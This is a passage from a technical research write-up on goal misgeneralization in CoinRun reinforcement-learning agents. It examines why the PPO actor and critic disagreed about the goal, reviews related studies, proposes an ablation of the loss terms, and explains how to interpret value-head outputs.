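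Of these terms, only clipping has a known bias that would favor "move right". When advantages are noisy, PPO's equal clipping limits tend to shift probability from rare actions to common ones, at least in language models. Moving right is presumably the most common action in CoinRun, so clipping could strengthen it beyond what the advantages justify. The actor would then move right more consistently on training levels, where that is usually correct anyway. This doesn't explain why it would keep moving right after passing the wall, unless a stronger habit also generalizes more widely. The entropy bonus would also have worked against any such effect.

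Advantage normalization could contribute noise. Once the agent succeeds on nearly every level, most of the remaining advantages reflect chance, and normalization scales them up. The actor may then keep changing in ways that matter beyond the wall but hardly matter on training levels. The drifting entropy weight could also make the actor more decisive than a coefficient of 0.01 suggests. Neither effect favors moving right over reaching the wall. If noise were the main cause, different training runs should produce different goals, but Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralized behavior was consistent across several random seeds. The 114 episodes can't settle this, because they aren't separate training runs.

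Reward normalization can't give the actor and critic different targets, since both learn from the same normalized rewards. Clipping the critic's loss might leave its predictions too low or out of date, but that would not explain why they peak at the wall, where they should have been highest in training.

### Evidence for different inductive biases

The actor and critic need different information, even when they share an objective. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) illustrates this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To accept or reject a part, the actor only needs to know whether it is defective. The critic predicts future rewards, so it needs to know how many parts are left. An actor given only the information the critic needs could not tell which parts to reject.

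CoinRun has a similar structure. With a discount of 0.999, a coin the agent is certain to reach in 300 steps is worth 7.4, while one it can reach immediately is worth 10. The critic therefore has to estimate how far away the end of the level is, and the wall is a good cue. The actor should mostly keep moving right whether the coin is near or far. This could explain why the critic relied on the wall and the actor didn't. It doesn't explain why the critic ignored the coin, which was just as reliable a cue in training. The wall takes up more of the image, which may have made it easier to learn.

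Garcin and colleagues measured the difference on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. They compared a PPO agent whose actor and critic shared most of their network with one that used separate networks, and estimated how much information each network's internal features carried.

| Information in the features | Separate actor, compared with shared | Separate critic, compared with shared |
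|---|---|---|
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that followed | +37% | +41% |

In the last row, the actor's features also carried more information about return, so the two networks don't specialize in everything. This apparently happened because the critic influenced which situations the agent visited. The critic does this through the advantages, so separating the networks doesn't make them independent.

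A difference like this can appear even when the critic is accurate. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) finds that features trained to predict value are not the best for predicting actions, even when the value estimates are reliable. Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that when the policy and value function share a network, accurate value predictions can rely on coincidences in the training levels, and that this reliance makes the policy worse on new levels.

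These results make Langosco and colleagues' explanation plausible but don't confirm it. Their actor and critic shared a network, so they had the same features and could differ only in how they used them. None of the other studies repeated the permeable-wall test. Attributing the disagreement to "different inductive biases" also doesn't identify which part of the architecture or training produced it.

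### The nearest existing experiments

The closest ablation is in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 levels with different entropy bonuses, starting from the usual 0.01. Larger bonuses could improve performance on unseen levels by more than dropout, data augmentation or the other regularization methods they tried, so the bonus can change how a policy generalizes. But the coin was at the far right in every test level, so an agent seeking the coin would have scored the same as one simply moving right.

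Entropy bonuses don't improve every kind of generalization. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that tuning the entropy bonus alone did not make agents cooperate reliably with new partners in the games Overcooked and Tag, although earlier work found that it helped in the card game Hanabi.

Other studies kept the loss terms fixed and changed the training data. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 PPO agents to reach colored shapes in mazes, all with an entropy bonus of 0.01 and a clip range of 0.2. The agents' preferences varied considerably with which objects they had trained on and in what order. An object's shape usually mattered more than its color, and preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different goal. Because all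 the agents had the same loss terms, those terms can't explain the differences between them, though they might still affect what the agents had in common.

Brown and Young also offer a simple model that gives each feature of an object a value and trains those values to maximize success plus $\tau$ times the entropy of the choice. Without distracting objects, training stops when the value of the goal object reaches $1/\tau$. If the values start at zero, halving $\tau$ doubles the final value of every object and leaves their order unchanged. In this model, the entropy weight $\tau$ controls how consistently an agent pursues its goals but not which goals it has. This is only a prediction about the actual entropy bonus, because the researchers fitted $\tau$ to the agents' behavior and did not vary the bonus.

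Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a narrower clip range of 0.1 and an entropy bonus of 0.001, a tenth of the usual size. Agents trained on random samples of levels still went to the corner of the maze where the cheese usually was, until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With training methods that favored levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return, 1% was enough. Goal misgeneralization therefore occurs with more than one combination of clip range and entropy bonus. However, the mazes also differ from CoinRun in many other ways, and the study did not compare the actor with its critic.

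### An ablation that would test the loss terms

A direct test would be to train CoinRun agents with the coin always at the wall and switch four features on or off: the entropy bonus, ratio clipping, advantage normalization, and sharing between the actor and critic networks. With ten random seeds for each of the 16 combinations and the roughly 30 GPU-hours per run that Langosco and colleagues needed, this would take about 4,800 GPU-hours.

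Removing clipping can make PPO unstable when it reuses data, and here it made three passes over each batch. A smaller learning rate in every run would make the comparison fairer. The analysis should also compare agents with similar training returns, because a weak agent might fail to reach the wall.

We would mainly measure how often each actor takes the action its critic rates highest. From a saved game state, we can try every action, rank the results by $r + \gamma V(s')$, and compare this ranking with the actor's probabilities. Doing this on training levels and permeable-wall levels would separate the two gaps. If a loss term creates a target gap, the disagreement should already appear in training levels and shrink when we remove the term. If inductive biases are responsible, the disagreement should appear mainly beyond the wall, persist when we remove all the terms, and perhaps change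 when the actor and critic use separate networks.

As another control, we could freeze a trained actor, collect its play on training levels, and fit several new critics to the same returns, each from different random initial weights. If all of their value estimates peak at the wall, the peak comes from the data and architecture. If they peak in different places outside the training data, the original critic's peak was partly due to chance.

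### How to read a value head

A value head predicts future reward under a particular policy, so a high value doesn't mean that a state is itself rewarding. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata et al., 2020) points out that in CoinRun, where the coin is the only reward, the value is essentially a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. With a discount of 0.999, a value of 86% of the coin's reward could mean an 86% chance of getting the coin immediately or certain success in 150 steps. The predicted value may therefore rise as the agent moves right only because the agent is closer to the coin. Comparing images from the same stage of a level, with and without the coin, largely avoids this problem.

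What else the number contains depends on how the critic trained.

| Training setup | What an accurate critic predicts | How to recover expected environment return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with an entropy bonus | Return of the current, partly random policy | No correction for that policy; fit a new critic to judge a less random one |
| SAC | Return plus weighted future entropy | Subtract $\tau\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k H_{t+k}\big]$, starting at $k=1$ for action values |
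| PPO with a KL penalty in the reward | Return minus future penalties | Add $\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})_{t+k}\big]$ |
| PPO with reward scaling | Return in scaled units | Multiply by the scale in use at the time |

In the PPO case, random action sampling can make a goal look less valuable than it is. Suppose an agent clears a lava pit 90% of the time when it samples its actions and 99% of the time when it takes the most probable ones. Ignoring discounting, a critic trained on the sampled play predicts 9 for a coin worth 10, which would look wrong if the agent were tested on its most probable actions and averaged 9.9. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) deals with a similar mismatch by first training the actor, then running it to collect fresh returns for the critic. Collecting returns from the less random policy in the same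 way would give a critic for that policy.

For SAC, correcting for the entropy term can reverse a conclusion. In the chain example, the soft critic gave wandering a positive value even though its return was negative. We can estimate the entropy term by running the policy, or train a second critic on the same data using only reward. The second critic is safer if the temperature has recently changed.

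With language models, we first have to check whether the reward included a KL penalty. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that the per-step reward may combine the task reward with such a penalty. If it does, a second head trained to predict only the penalties would supply the correction. *T1* (2026) trains a language model to work in a computer terminal, and its value head is easier to interpret. It uses no discounting and one fixed reward scale, so the critic is trained to predict an attempt's final score from what the agent has done so far.

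Multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which state has the highest value. The scaling matters when we compare values with game scores, or with values from another stage of training, where the running scale may have been different. Multiplying the values can't undo the Atari practice of replacing rewards with their signs, because the critic never receives the rewards' original sizes.

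Even a corrected value may depend on something other than what it appears to measure. Hilton and colleagues found that their critic's prediction rose from 95% to 98% for one step when it mistook a yellow-brown background shape beside a wall for a coin. At another point, the prediction fell from 94% to 85% because the critic's features confused the agent with a buzzsaw. Accuracy on familiar data doesn't rule out such errors elsewhere. *T1* monitors how much of the variation in returns its critic explains, which is a useful check during training, but a CoinRun critic could score well on it and still be wrong about the permeable wall.

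We need to observe an actor's choices to find out what it pursues. Brown and Young put each of their agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, using 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They then gave every object a score, as chess ratings do for players. The scores predicted which object an agent would reach first more often in 89.7% of the pairs that were not used to fit them. The test needed no value head, and it could reveal goals that differed from those the agent's critic favored.
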